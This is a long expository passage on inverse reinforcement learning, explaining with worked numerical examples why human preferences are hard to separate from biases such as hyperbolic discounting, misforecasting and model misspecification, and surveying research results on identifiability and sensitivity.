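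For people, the positive claim depends on all five premises of the argument. If, purely for illustration, each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. Recovering more rewards from simulated agents bears directly only on the first premise, and even certainty about that premise would raise the figure only to 41%.

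## Telling preferences from biases when many biases are allowed

Preferences look easiest to infer when the observer allows for only a few biases. Suppose someone reaches a donut shop by a roundabout path, and the observer considers two explanations with equal priors. A naive walker who prefers the cafe would take this path with probability 0.2, and a donut lover whose choices are noisy would take it with probability 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person prefers the cafe is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8.

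A third candidate might be a donut lover who enjoys the walk and would also take this path with probability 0.2. If all three candidates have equal priors, the probability that the person prefers the cafe falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05 + 0.2) = 0.44, although the observed path is the same. Part of the drop occurs because two of the three candidates now love donuts. If the two donut lovers instead share a prior of one half, the probability is 0.62.

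Observing more walks doesn't fix this. If the person takes the same path ten times, an observer who considers only the two original candidates reaches odds of about a million to one in favour of the cafe. With all three candidates and equal priors, the probability that the person prefers the cafe settles at 0.5, because the cafe lover and the donut lover who enjoys walking predict this path equally well. The third candidate isn't far-fetched, since people in the restaurant experiments suggested that Beth liked a long walk, which the model had no way to represent.

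### A complete record of behaviour

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the plan of inferring a user's preferences and then acting on them, and asks what difficulty would remain with unlimited data. His "easy" version of the problem gives the observer unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

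The table already predicts the person perfectly, so greater accuracy can't help. An assistant that relied on it could only imitate the person, including their mistakes. To do better, it has to identify which choices were mistakes, so Christiano considers the model of human error the main part of the problem. He doubts that such a model is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

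Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about this situation. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p describes how the person turns preferences into actions, including any biases. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and must infer both p and the reward function R.

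They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof defines a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Mindermann and Armstrong also construct particular pairs that fit. They define the reverse of a planner, −p, by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so −p does with a reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

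(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A person who wanted the opposite of everything and planned in reverse would therefore behave exactly like the real person. Applied to the daily smoker, the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to nearby temptation | Health is worth more than cigarettes | The smoker wants to quit and keeps failing |
| The same planner, reversed | The negative of that reward | The smoker wants to be ill, but plans as if wanting the opposite |
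| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | The smoker wants nothing and smokes by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | The smoker wants every cigarette smoked and every one skipped |

All four fit the complete record perfectly, but an assistant that acted on the second would work against the smoker at every step. Mindermann and Armstrong add, based on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the observed behaviour.

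The same problem appears in Bayesian inference. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners, weighted by each planner's prior probability, so it is undefined without a prior over planners. The short list of walkers served as that prior and accounted for most of the apparent success.

### Why simplicity may not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that favoring simplicity doesn't exclude cases like a smoker who plans in reverse, even though they sound contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

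Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour become a program for the policy once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last two pairs in the table are close to this minimum because each adds only a short instruction to the policy, such as "output this whatever the reward". Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the pair with the opposite reward is about as long as the true one.

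This argument depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair is written as a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which instructions like these add at most a small constant to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but Mindermann and Armstrong note that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

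They also conjecture that the true pair is longer than the absurd ones, partly because a realistic account of a person has to include the size of every bias. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures and individuals, and can even depend on the order of the questions. So any particular way of dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes contains information that isn't in the behaviour. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because if people would endorse many different divisions, one of them might be short.

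The argument about the opposite reward doesn't depend on the conjecture. A prior could still favour one pair over the other, because pairs of about the same length can differ in probability. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, a pair that is ten bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. But the argument gives no reason to expect that the shorter pair would be the true one.

### A patient person who looks impatient

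Nobody seriously believes that smokers plan in reverse, so an observer could rule out that explanation by hand. Some rival explanations are much harder to dismiss. For example, *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes a person who cares about next year as much as today but forecasts it poorly.

One of their examples is a driver who sees a pothole ahead. She would lose 2 units of utility by swerving and 4 by hitting the pothole. Most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, so on average a driver in her position expects to lose only 1.3 by hitting it, and drives on. An observer who knew the pothole's true size might conclude that she doesn't care what happens a few seconds from now.

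In the general model, a reward at delay t has a true utility u that the agent doesn't know. The agent imagines the reward and gets a signal equal to u plus random error. The variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, so it is σ²t, where σ² is the variance at a delay of one period. The agent starts with a normal prior for u, with mean μ and variance v, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its forecast is

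μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/v

The further off the reward is, the less the agent trusts the signal and the closer its forecast stays to the prior mean μ. If μ is zero, the average forecast is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic discounting formula with α in place of the discount rate k.

This agent also reverses its preferences. In the earlier choice between 10 units now and 15 next week, with α = 1, its average forecasts equal the hyperbolic discounter's values. It therefore usually takes the 10, but if both rewards are another 25 weeks away, it chooses the 15 more often than the 10. It changes its mind as the rewards get closer because it sees the near one more clearly, not because its self-control fails.

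Gabaix and Laibson then imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a model of true discounting to this agent's choices. They prove that the scientist's estimated discount function will be the agent's D(t), scaled to equal 1 at zero delay, even though the agent doesn't discount. The scientist's model also predicts the choice probabilities exactly, so the scientist can't detect the error from the fit.

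The right kind of help depends on which explanation is true. Better information about the future would make the forecaster act patiently, but someone who gives in to temptation may already know everything relevant, as Fred the smoker does in the online textbook.

Some evidence can separate them. The forecaster never wants to restrict its own choices, so Beth's detour around the donut shop would count against this explanation, though Alice's path would not. Gabaix and Laibson point out that most experiments find only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. Their model also predicts that people will look more patient when they have more experience, more time to think or better information. In one study they cite, teaching older workers how much retiring later would raise their Social Security payments increased labour supply by four percentage points over the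 next year.

Tests like these change what a person knows and then check whether their behaviour changes. More records of the same choices wouldn't distinguish preferences from biases, and economists who estimate present bias from field data have to add their own restrictions. A real person may both discount the future and forecast it badly, as Gabaix and Laibson accept.

### Rewards that stay ambiguous when the planner is known

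Suppose the observer somehow knows exactly how the person plans. Many reward functions would still produce the same behaviour. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward to

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where the action might lead, and γ is the factor by which an exponential discounter multiplies rewards for each step of delay. This change is called *potential shaping*. It raises the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Softmax choices depend only on differences between actions, so they stay the same.

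On the street map, for example, let Φ be 5 at the fork and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The walker loses 4.5 by stepping onto the fork and gains 5 by taking any step off it. Discounted by one step, the gain of 5 is worth 4.5, so the two cancel. Someone who hated arriving at the fork and loved leaving it would walk exactly like someone who didn't care about it. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) proves that potential shaping never changes a softmax planner's behaviour. Kang credits earlier work, including a 2002 result by econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, with showing that no other ambiguity remains if the observer knows the transitions, the discount factor and the scale of the noise.

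The ambiguity does no harm while the map stays the same, but it can matter when the map changes. Suppose the step onto the fork crosses a drawbridge, and half the time the walker ends up on a different road. Under the altered reward, the walker still loses 4.5 by trying to cross but reaches the fork only half the time, so the later gain of 4.5 averages only 2.25. An assistant that had learned this reward would therefore undervalue the crossing by 2.25.

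Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards, and calls it a normalisation because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. But in the drawbridge case, different ways of fixing the reward lead to different advice. To give advice there, the observer needs the fixed reward to match what the action is actually worth.

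This ambiguity gets worse if people don't discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies the naive and sophisticated agents from the restaurant model, along with a *resolute* agent, which makes a plan at the start and sticks to it. All three have softmax noise.

They illustrate the difference with a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, buying a membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Leaving noise aside, the resolute agent buys a membership and exercises. The naive agent buys one but goes home, while the sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy one.

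Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward only up to a version of potential shaping adapted to that agent. They don't have an exact result for resolute agents. The proofs assume an *episodic* environment, in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

An invented rival to their gym-goer shows how much this ambiguity can hide. Both people in the table below are naive and have k = 1:

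| | Wants to get fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, judged at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

At each decision, the two people see the same difference in value between their options, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities, however noisy those choices are. An observer who knew k and knew that the person was naive still couldn't tell which of the two they were watching, even after a million visits. The observer therefore couldn't tell whether the person would be grateful for help getting to the gym or better off left alone.

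The main theorem generalises this. Suppose someone infers a person's reward function from behaviour under one discount function and uses it to predict what the person would do under another. If the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, then for nearly every episodic environment and every reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. This holds for all three kinds of agent. If the two discount functions give the same weight to a reward one step away but differ later, Skalse and Abate show that the problem still arises in at least some environments.

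An assistant helping the naive gym-goer follow through on a sensible plan would need this kind of calculation, because it would have to plan for them without their discounting. Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone can fail to capture such a person's preferences. Their result concerns behaviour in one environment and doesn't settle what an observer could learn from several.

### More than one map

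A different environment would let us tell the two gym members apart. If a pill provided the benefits of exercise without the effort, the one who wanted to get fit would buy it and the other wouldn't.

Observing an agent in varied environments works well for inferring its reward when the observer knows how the agent plans. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can freely choose how actions lead to states needs only a few experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two environments or two discount rates are typically enough for softmax-type planners. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether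 a set of environments will identify the reward up to a constant. Full identification may not be necessary, since Rawat and Rust describe a proof that learning a reward from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that it transfers to a new environment.

A known bias can also make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole in the map and rewards in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from its path. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

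The results are weaker when even one feature of the planner is unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports an experiment on a toy problem with two demonstrators whose discount factors the observer did not know. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward reproduced both demonstrators' behaviour, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. When the observer used the full set of demonstrators, only the true discount factors fit their behaviour.

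Adding demonstrators worked there because the unknown part of the planner was only a few numbers. If the planner could be anything, adding environments wouldn't rule out the reversed pair, because a person with the opposite reward and a planner that flips the sign of its reward would act the same as the real person on every map. Mindermann and Armstrong explicitly make this contrast with Amin and Singh.

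### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People constantly attribute wants and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. One might be that a smoker is more likely to want good health than disease. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

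The most common assumption is that people do reasonably well by their own standards. This excludes the reversed pair, because a person who did nearly as well as possible by the true reward would do nearly as badly as possible by its opposite. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) makes the assumption precise. It has the observer state in advance how far each of several imperfect demonstrators might fall short, then studies which rewards remain possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the learner eventually does well, to prove their guarantees for people who are still learning.

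But assuming competence doesn't exclude the other absurd pairs. Someone who wants to do exactly what they do counts as perfectly competent, and so does someone who wants nothing, because no action can go against their preferences. To exclude these pairs, the observer must also assume something about the reward. The restaurant model does this by attaching utility to restaurants and not to individual steps. This prevents it from explaining every detour as a love of detours, but it also gives the wrong answer about someone who does enjoy the walk.

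Other assumptions concern beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly believes the robot can leave the left side of the grid and reappear on the right. This person prefers that the robot move left, so an observer who assumes people understand the grid infers a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy ask people to compare short stretches of behaviour and score each stretch by the rewards along the way plus V, the person's estimate of the rewards that would follow. By fitting the rewards and V separately, they can recover the right preferences even if V is mistaken. The proof assumes that some reward function represents what the person wants, and that the person ranks each stretch by the future they imagine after it. Someone who chose on impulse would violate the second assumption.

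The observer could also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. But Mindermann and Armstrong caution that people are partly unaware of their own biases, and that their judgements of their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

### Learning the biases

We may not be able to list every human bias, but a program might learn from data how a person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this on simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They generated random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares each, where a move could accidentally send the agent sideways. The agents were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, or overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind came with and without softmax noise, making twelve in all.

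The program used a neural network as the planner. It could train the network to reproduce an agent's policies from known rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the output matched what the agent did. Shah and colleagues knew that this would fail without further assumptions, because of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps, and added one of two other assumptions:

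- In the first method, the program knew the agent's rewards on 7,000 maps. It learned the planner from those, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others.
- In the second, it knew none of the rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 maps.

For comparison, the same network inferred rewards on the assumption that the agent was optimal, or that it was optimal apart from softmax noise. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour. They scored each method by planning perfectly with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this obtained:

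| Agent | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Learns planner, some rewards known | Learns planner, assumes near-optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

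On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one, but using a neural network lowered performance. For an optimal agent, the exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues write that this loss dwarfs the benefit of learning the bias. In the table's averages, the two look similar in size, since the first method gained about 10 points over assuming softmax noise.

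The exact planner also did better than the learned ones on the naive agent without noise, although it ignored the bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that if an agent eventually reaches the best square, the observer can find that square by assuming the agent is optimal. If so, these maps were easier than Alice's, where the naive walker ends up at the donut shop instead of the cafe.

One version of the second method skipped the training on optimal agents. It obtained the same 2.6% of the maximum reward for every agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with the agent it had watched. Yet on new maps with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 71.1% of the naive agent's actions, compared with 61.8% for the version that had started from optimal agents and recovered most of the reward. Anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked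 the version that had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

Both successful methods are harder to apply to people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a person probably has different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from one task may not fit another. The first method also needs tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. A chess player presumably wants to win, but someone's mistakes at chess may not help much in explaining why they smoke. For the foreseeable future, Shah and colleagues recommend that programs learn from data but also use what researchers already know about human biases.

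Christiano thinks a simple model of error can be good enough in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences and it may be unclear what a person who made no mistakes would do.

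## Errors when the person's real bias is missing from the model

A shorter list of possible biases leaves fewer explanations that fit the person's behavior, but the list may omit the person's real bias. The model is then misspecified, which Steinhardt and Evans describe as a problem related to non-identifiability but distinct from it.

When the model is misspecified, more data can make the observer increasingly certain of a wrong answer. This differs from an unidentifiable reward, where the observer stays undecided between several answers even with more data, as with the cafe lover and the donut lover who enjoys walking.

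The hyperbolic discounter in the first donut example prefers the cafe but turns in at the donut shop 55% of the time. Suppose the observer considers only two kinds of walker, a donut lover and a cafe lover, neither of whom discounts. Each visit to the donut shop then multiplies the odds in favour of the donut lover by about 3,000, and each time the walker passes the shop without going in, the odds are divided by the same factor. After 55 visits in 100 occasions, the observer's odds that the walker prefers donuts exceed 10³⁴ to 1.

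Neither candidate is plausible, since each would almost never make the choices that the walker made about half the time. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates the observer has included. An observer who could also adjust the noise would be less certain, but would still infer a slight preference for donuts.

### Nine days to finish a task

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a procrastinator named Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1 and earns a reward of R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A perfect planner would do the task on the first day if R were more than 1, and otherwise never. Alice waits for eight days and does the task on the ninth.

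Steinhardt and Evans inferred R with two models. One assumed that Alice plans perfectly apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting at an unknown rate. After Alice had waited six days, the model without discounting assigned a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work. An assistant that relied on it might have turned the task down on her behalf. When Alice finished on the ninth day, the model's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had been before the first day, because it now treated her whole record as noise.

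A calculation with invented values shows why. It sets α to 5 and leaves out the tiny penalty for delay. Someone with R = 3 expects to do the task tomorrow if not today, so working today and waiting are worth almost the same to them. Under softmax, they work on any given day with a probability of about one half. Someone with R = 0 nearly always waits.

| | R = 3, α = 5 | R = 0, α = 5 | Any R, random choices |
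|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for six days | 1.6% | 95% | 1.6% |
| Waits for eight days, then works | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The first six days favour R = 0 over R = 3 by about 60 to 1, and each further day of waiting nearly doubles those odds, so a longer deadline makes the error worse. After the ninth day, the person's choices are unlikely under every explanation in the table. Random choices would give no information about R, so the more weight the model puts on noise, the closer its estimate moves back to the prior.

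Discounting explains the same record without any accidents. Suppose the reward arrives one day after the work and k = 1. A naive discounter values working today at R/2 − 1 and working tomorrow at R/3 − 1/2, and so prefers tomorrow if R is less than 3. The ninth day is the last chance to work, and the discounter works then if R is more than 2. Anyone with an R between 2 and 3 would therefore wait for eight days and do the task on the ninth.

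The model that allowed for discounting never became confident that Alice didn't care about the task. This is an improvement, but Alice may have been busy for the first eight days, which neither model can represent. In that case, the discounting model could wrongly attribute her delay to procrastination.

### Bringing a donut to someone on a diet

Psychologists often describe decisions as the product of a fast, automatic *system 1* and a slower, deliberate *system 2*. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) puts such an agent in a grid world with a donut and a kale smoothie. For system 1, the donut is worth 1 and the smoothie 0. For system 2, which takes the agent's diet into account, the donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1.

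System 2 chooses, but it incurs a penalty for overriding system 1. The penalty is ψ, set to 5 in the experiment, multiplied by the reward that system 1 gives up. If both snacks are within reach, the kale is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to system 2 after this penalty and the donut is worth −1, so the agent eats the donut. System 1 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.6 per step, so the agent has more self-control at a distance. For passing up a donut five steps away, the penalty is only about 5 × 0.6⁵, or 0.4. An agent that starts far enough away walks around the donut to reach the kale.

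Peysakhovich generated 50 noisy paths from starting squares across the grid and gave the inference program the true discount rates. Standard IRL still inferred that the agent liked donuts, because the agent ate the donut when it started nearby, and a rational agent would do so only if donuts had a positive reward. An assistant relying on this inference would bring the agent a donut rather than nothing, which would leave the agent worse off whether it ate the donut or not. By system 2's standards, having no donut nearby is worth 0, eating one is worth −1, and refusing one is worth −5 because of the self-control it takes.

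This loss of welfare is inferred from the model, as Peysakhovich didn't simulate an assistant. It also depends on Peysakhovich's explicit assumption that system 2's reward is what the agent truly wants. If both systems' rewards counted equally, the donut's value would be 1 − 1 = 0, and eating it would do no harm.

A model with two systems recovered the right preferences if it described both systems correctly. System 1 came in two versions. One planned as if it would control every step after the current one, and the other took later compromises into account. A program that assumed the first version but observed the second made the same kind of mistake as standard IRL. A program with the reverse error still ranked the snacks correctly.

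### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is zero if both give every action the same probability and grows as they differ.

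The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observations, a person could behave as closely to the model as we like while the model gets their reward badly wrong. In one example, an observer sees a person pick 1 from the numbers between 0 and 1, and infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low numbers, but wildly overvalue an interval around 1 that is too narrow to have much effect on their overall behaviour. Hong and his co-authors consider such cases unlikely, which seems right, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

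The encouraging result is a bound on the average squared error in the reward's parameters:

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average divergence between the model and the person in the states the person visits. The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of only nine squares, where going up is best if the reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the squared error. Halving D halves that limit, but the actual squared error could still rise while staying below it.

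In their experiments, more accurate models of human behaviour did lead to more accurate inferred rewards. They tested simulated agents that were short-sighted or overconfident about where their moves would take them, and then 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program had to infer the pad's position, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' own behaviour into the model.

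This is useful evidence from real people, but the game made inference easy in two ways. The unknown reward was a single number that the researchers had chosen, and each improvement moved the model directly towards what the players did. A researcher who adds a bias from a psychology textbook can't be sure it will bring the model closer to what people do.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. A wrong value for the softmax parameter α is harmless because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the ranking of policies. If the observer only needs to know the best policy, it is also harmless to assume softmax when the person's errors follow a different pattern, as long as the best action is always the most likely one. Temptation doesn't meet this condition, since a naive walker at the fork is more likely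 to choose the donuts.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, however small the error. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate, who wrote the paper, had earlier expected a nearly correct discount factor to be enough.

The reason is potential shaping. The altered reward in the earlier example subtracted 4.5 for stepping onto the fork and added 5 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, these amounts cancel at any scale, so an observer who assumes that factor can't rule out a version with both numbers a thousand times larger. But if the person's factor is really 0.91, the later 5,000 is worth 4,550 when they step onto the fork, where they lose only 4,500. Under this reward, every trip through the fork would be worth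 50, far more than any restaurant.

On the restaurant map, only restaurants carry rewards, which excludes this case. Suppose donuts are worth 6 and are one step from the fork, while a cafe is four steps away. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 will walk on to the cafe only if it is worth at least 8.23. With a factor of 0.91, the minimum is 7.96, so the error is about 3%. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor doesn't matter if only a single transition carries any reward. Restricting the possible rewards can therefore prevent large errors, but only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

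The later paper also objects to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. A reward of 0.01 for donuts and 0.02 for the cafe is numerically very close to the reverse, though the preferences are opposite. Doubling every reward counts as a large error but changes no preference. These are fair criticisms of the bound, but they matter less for inferring the position of a landing pad than for inferring a reward function about which the observer knows almost nothing in advance, which is much more like inferring human values.

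### What mistakes can reveal

The optimist who risked the hole in the map revealed more about the rewards than a rational agent did. *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, proves that random mistakes can help in the same way. Suppose one action is worth some positive amount and another is worth nothing. A perfect planner always takes the first, so an observer never learns how much it is worth. A softmax chooser with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if 2 and 95% if 3, so the frequency of the mistakes shows how strong the preference is.

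Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. Chan and his co-authors simulated a driver merging between two cars, with four equally likely values for how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the value. One who planned three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. An observer who knew the planning horizon typically gave the true value a probability of about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, but 25%, no better than chance, after watching the far-sighted one. In small, randomly generated decision problems, seven of the eight biases they tried made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias.

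But the program has to know about the bias. If it wrongly assumed softmax noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the kind of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming softmax noise, and even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another helped. However, the program needed a precise model of the bias to get the full benefit, and each simulated person had only one bias.

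### Adding one bias at a time

Adding biases to the model as psychologists discover them does not always bring the inferred reward closer to the truth. When a person has more than one bias, the resulting errors can cancel out, so modeling only some of the biases can make the inference worse.

Suppose someone would value a prize at 10 if they had it now. They have a 40% chance of receiving it tomorrow, but believe the chance is 80%. They also discount hyperbolically with k = 1, which halves the value of anything a day away. They will pay up to 0.8 × 10/2 = 4 for this chance, exactly what a patient and well-informed person would pay. An observer who knows the true odds and sees them pay 4 could reach several conclusions:

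| Biases in the observer's model | Inferred value of the prize |
|---|---|
| None | 4/0.4 = 10 |
| Discounting | 4/(0.4 × ½) = 20 |
| Overoptimism | 4/0.8 = 5 |
| Discounting and overoptimism | 4/(0.8 × ½) = 10 |

The observer who assumes no bias gets the right answer by luck. Adding discounting to the model, a bias this person really has, doubles the estimate. This is consistent with the bound that Hong and colleagues proved, which depends on how closely the model matches the person's overall behaviour given their true reward, not on how many of their biases it includes. The observer wouldn't notice the mistake from this one choice, because all four models fit a payment of 4 perfectly.

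An observer who considers all four models will include the correct one, but can't tell whether the prize is worth 5, 10 or 20. The problem is now non-identifiability rather than misspecification. Other offers would help distinguish the models. If the person could have the prize immediately and for certain, they would pay 10, which rules out the models with only one bias. If they could have it for certain tomorrow, they would pay 5, which rules out the model with no bias. This test is much harder to run on a smoker, because nobody can offer the health benefits of quitting immediately and for certain.

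## From a few squares to a large and partly unknown world

The restaurant map was small enough for a program to check every possibility, and the researchers who drew it knew everything on it. A person's surroundings can be in far more states than any program can list, and nobody can say for certain which facts the list should include. Faster computers help with the number of states, but not with deciding which facts to include.

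### Counting states

A state has to include everything that affects what the walker should do next. A 10-by-10 map with four shops, each open or closed, has 100 × 2⁴ = 1,600 states. Ten more yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining or the walker has cash, raise the number to 1,638,400. If the walker has to discover these 14 facts along the way, the state also has to include what the walker knows. For each fact, the walker may know it is true, know it is false, or not know, which gives 100 × 3¹⁴, or about 478 million states.

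The mathematician Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the *curse of dimensionality*. He was thinking of continuous quantities, such as money or the time of day, which a program usually has to divide into steps. Six quantities with ten steps each give a million combinations, and a seventh makes it ten million. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, in the worst case, the computation needed for such problems grows exponentially with any algorithm, although some problems are easier because they have a special structure.

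A standard planning method repeatedly goes through every state, considering each action and every state it could lead to. With four actions, one pass takes about 10 million operations for 1,600 states and about 11 trillion for 1,638,400. Street maps are one of the easier cases because a step leads only to a neighbouring square, so the work can grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

Inference requires repeating this work for each candidate reward function, because each must be solved separately. The walker may also care about the new facts themselves. If each of the ten facts needs its own reward, and each reward has ten possible values, the number of candidates grows by a factor of ten billion.

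Rawat and Rust describe a shortcut that economists use. Economists estimate from the data how often people take each action in each state, then use those frequencies to forecast what a person will do later. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the program can do most of the planning calculation once, instead of repeating it for every set of weights. The shortcut makes the reward estimates noisier, and it assumes that people forecast their own choices correctly, which a naive discounter doesn't do.

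### What approximation gives up

The usual remedy for a very large number of states is *function approximation*. A planner normally stores a separate value for each state, which is the total discounted reward the walker can expect from there on. An approximate planner instead computes the value from a description of the state, using a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers, often a neural network. The true values satisfy Bellman's equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. The program samples some states and adjusts the formula until the two sides of the equation nearly match, and can then estimate values for states it has never tried. Researchers have fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, so computation on this scale is possible in practice.

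But a near match doesn't guarantee accurate values. Rawat and Rust's bound allows an error in the values as large as the biggest mismatch in any state divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a mismatch of 0.01 allows an error of 1. The program also checks only a sample of states, so it may miss the biggest mismatch. Errors in the values can change the predicted choice only if they vary between states, because choices depend on differences in value.

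In the donut example, the naive walker at the fork compared donuts worth 3.0 with a cafe worth 2.8. Suppose an approximate planner is right everywhere except on the road from the fork to the cafe, which it overvalues by 0.3. An observer using this planner would infer from the walk that the cafe was worth between 10.5 and 13.5, which excludes the true value of 14. The correct range is 10.5 to 15.

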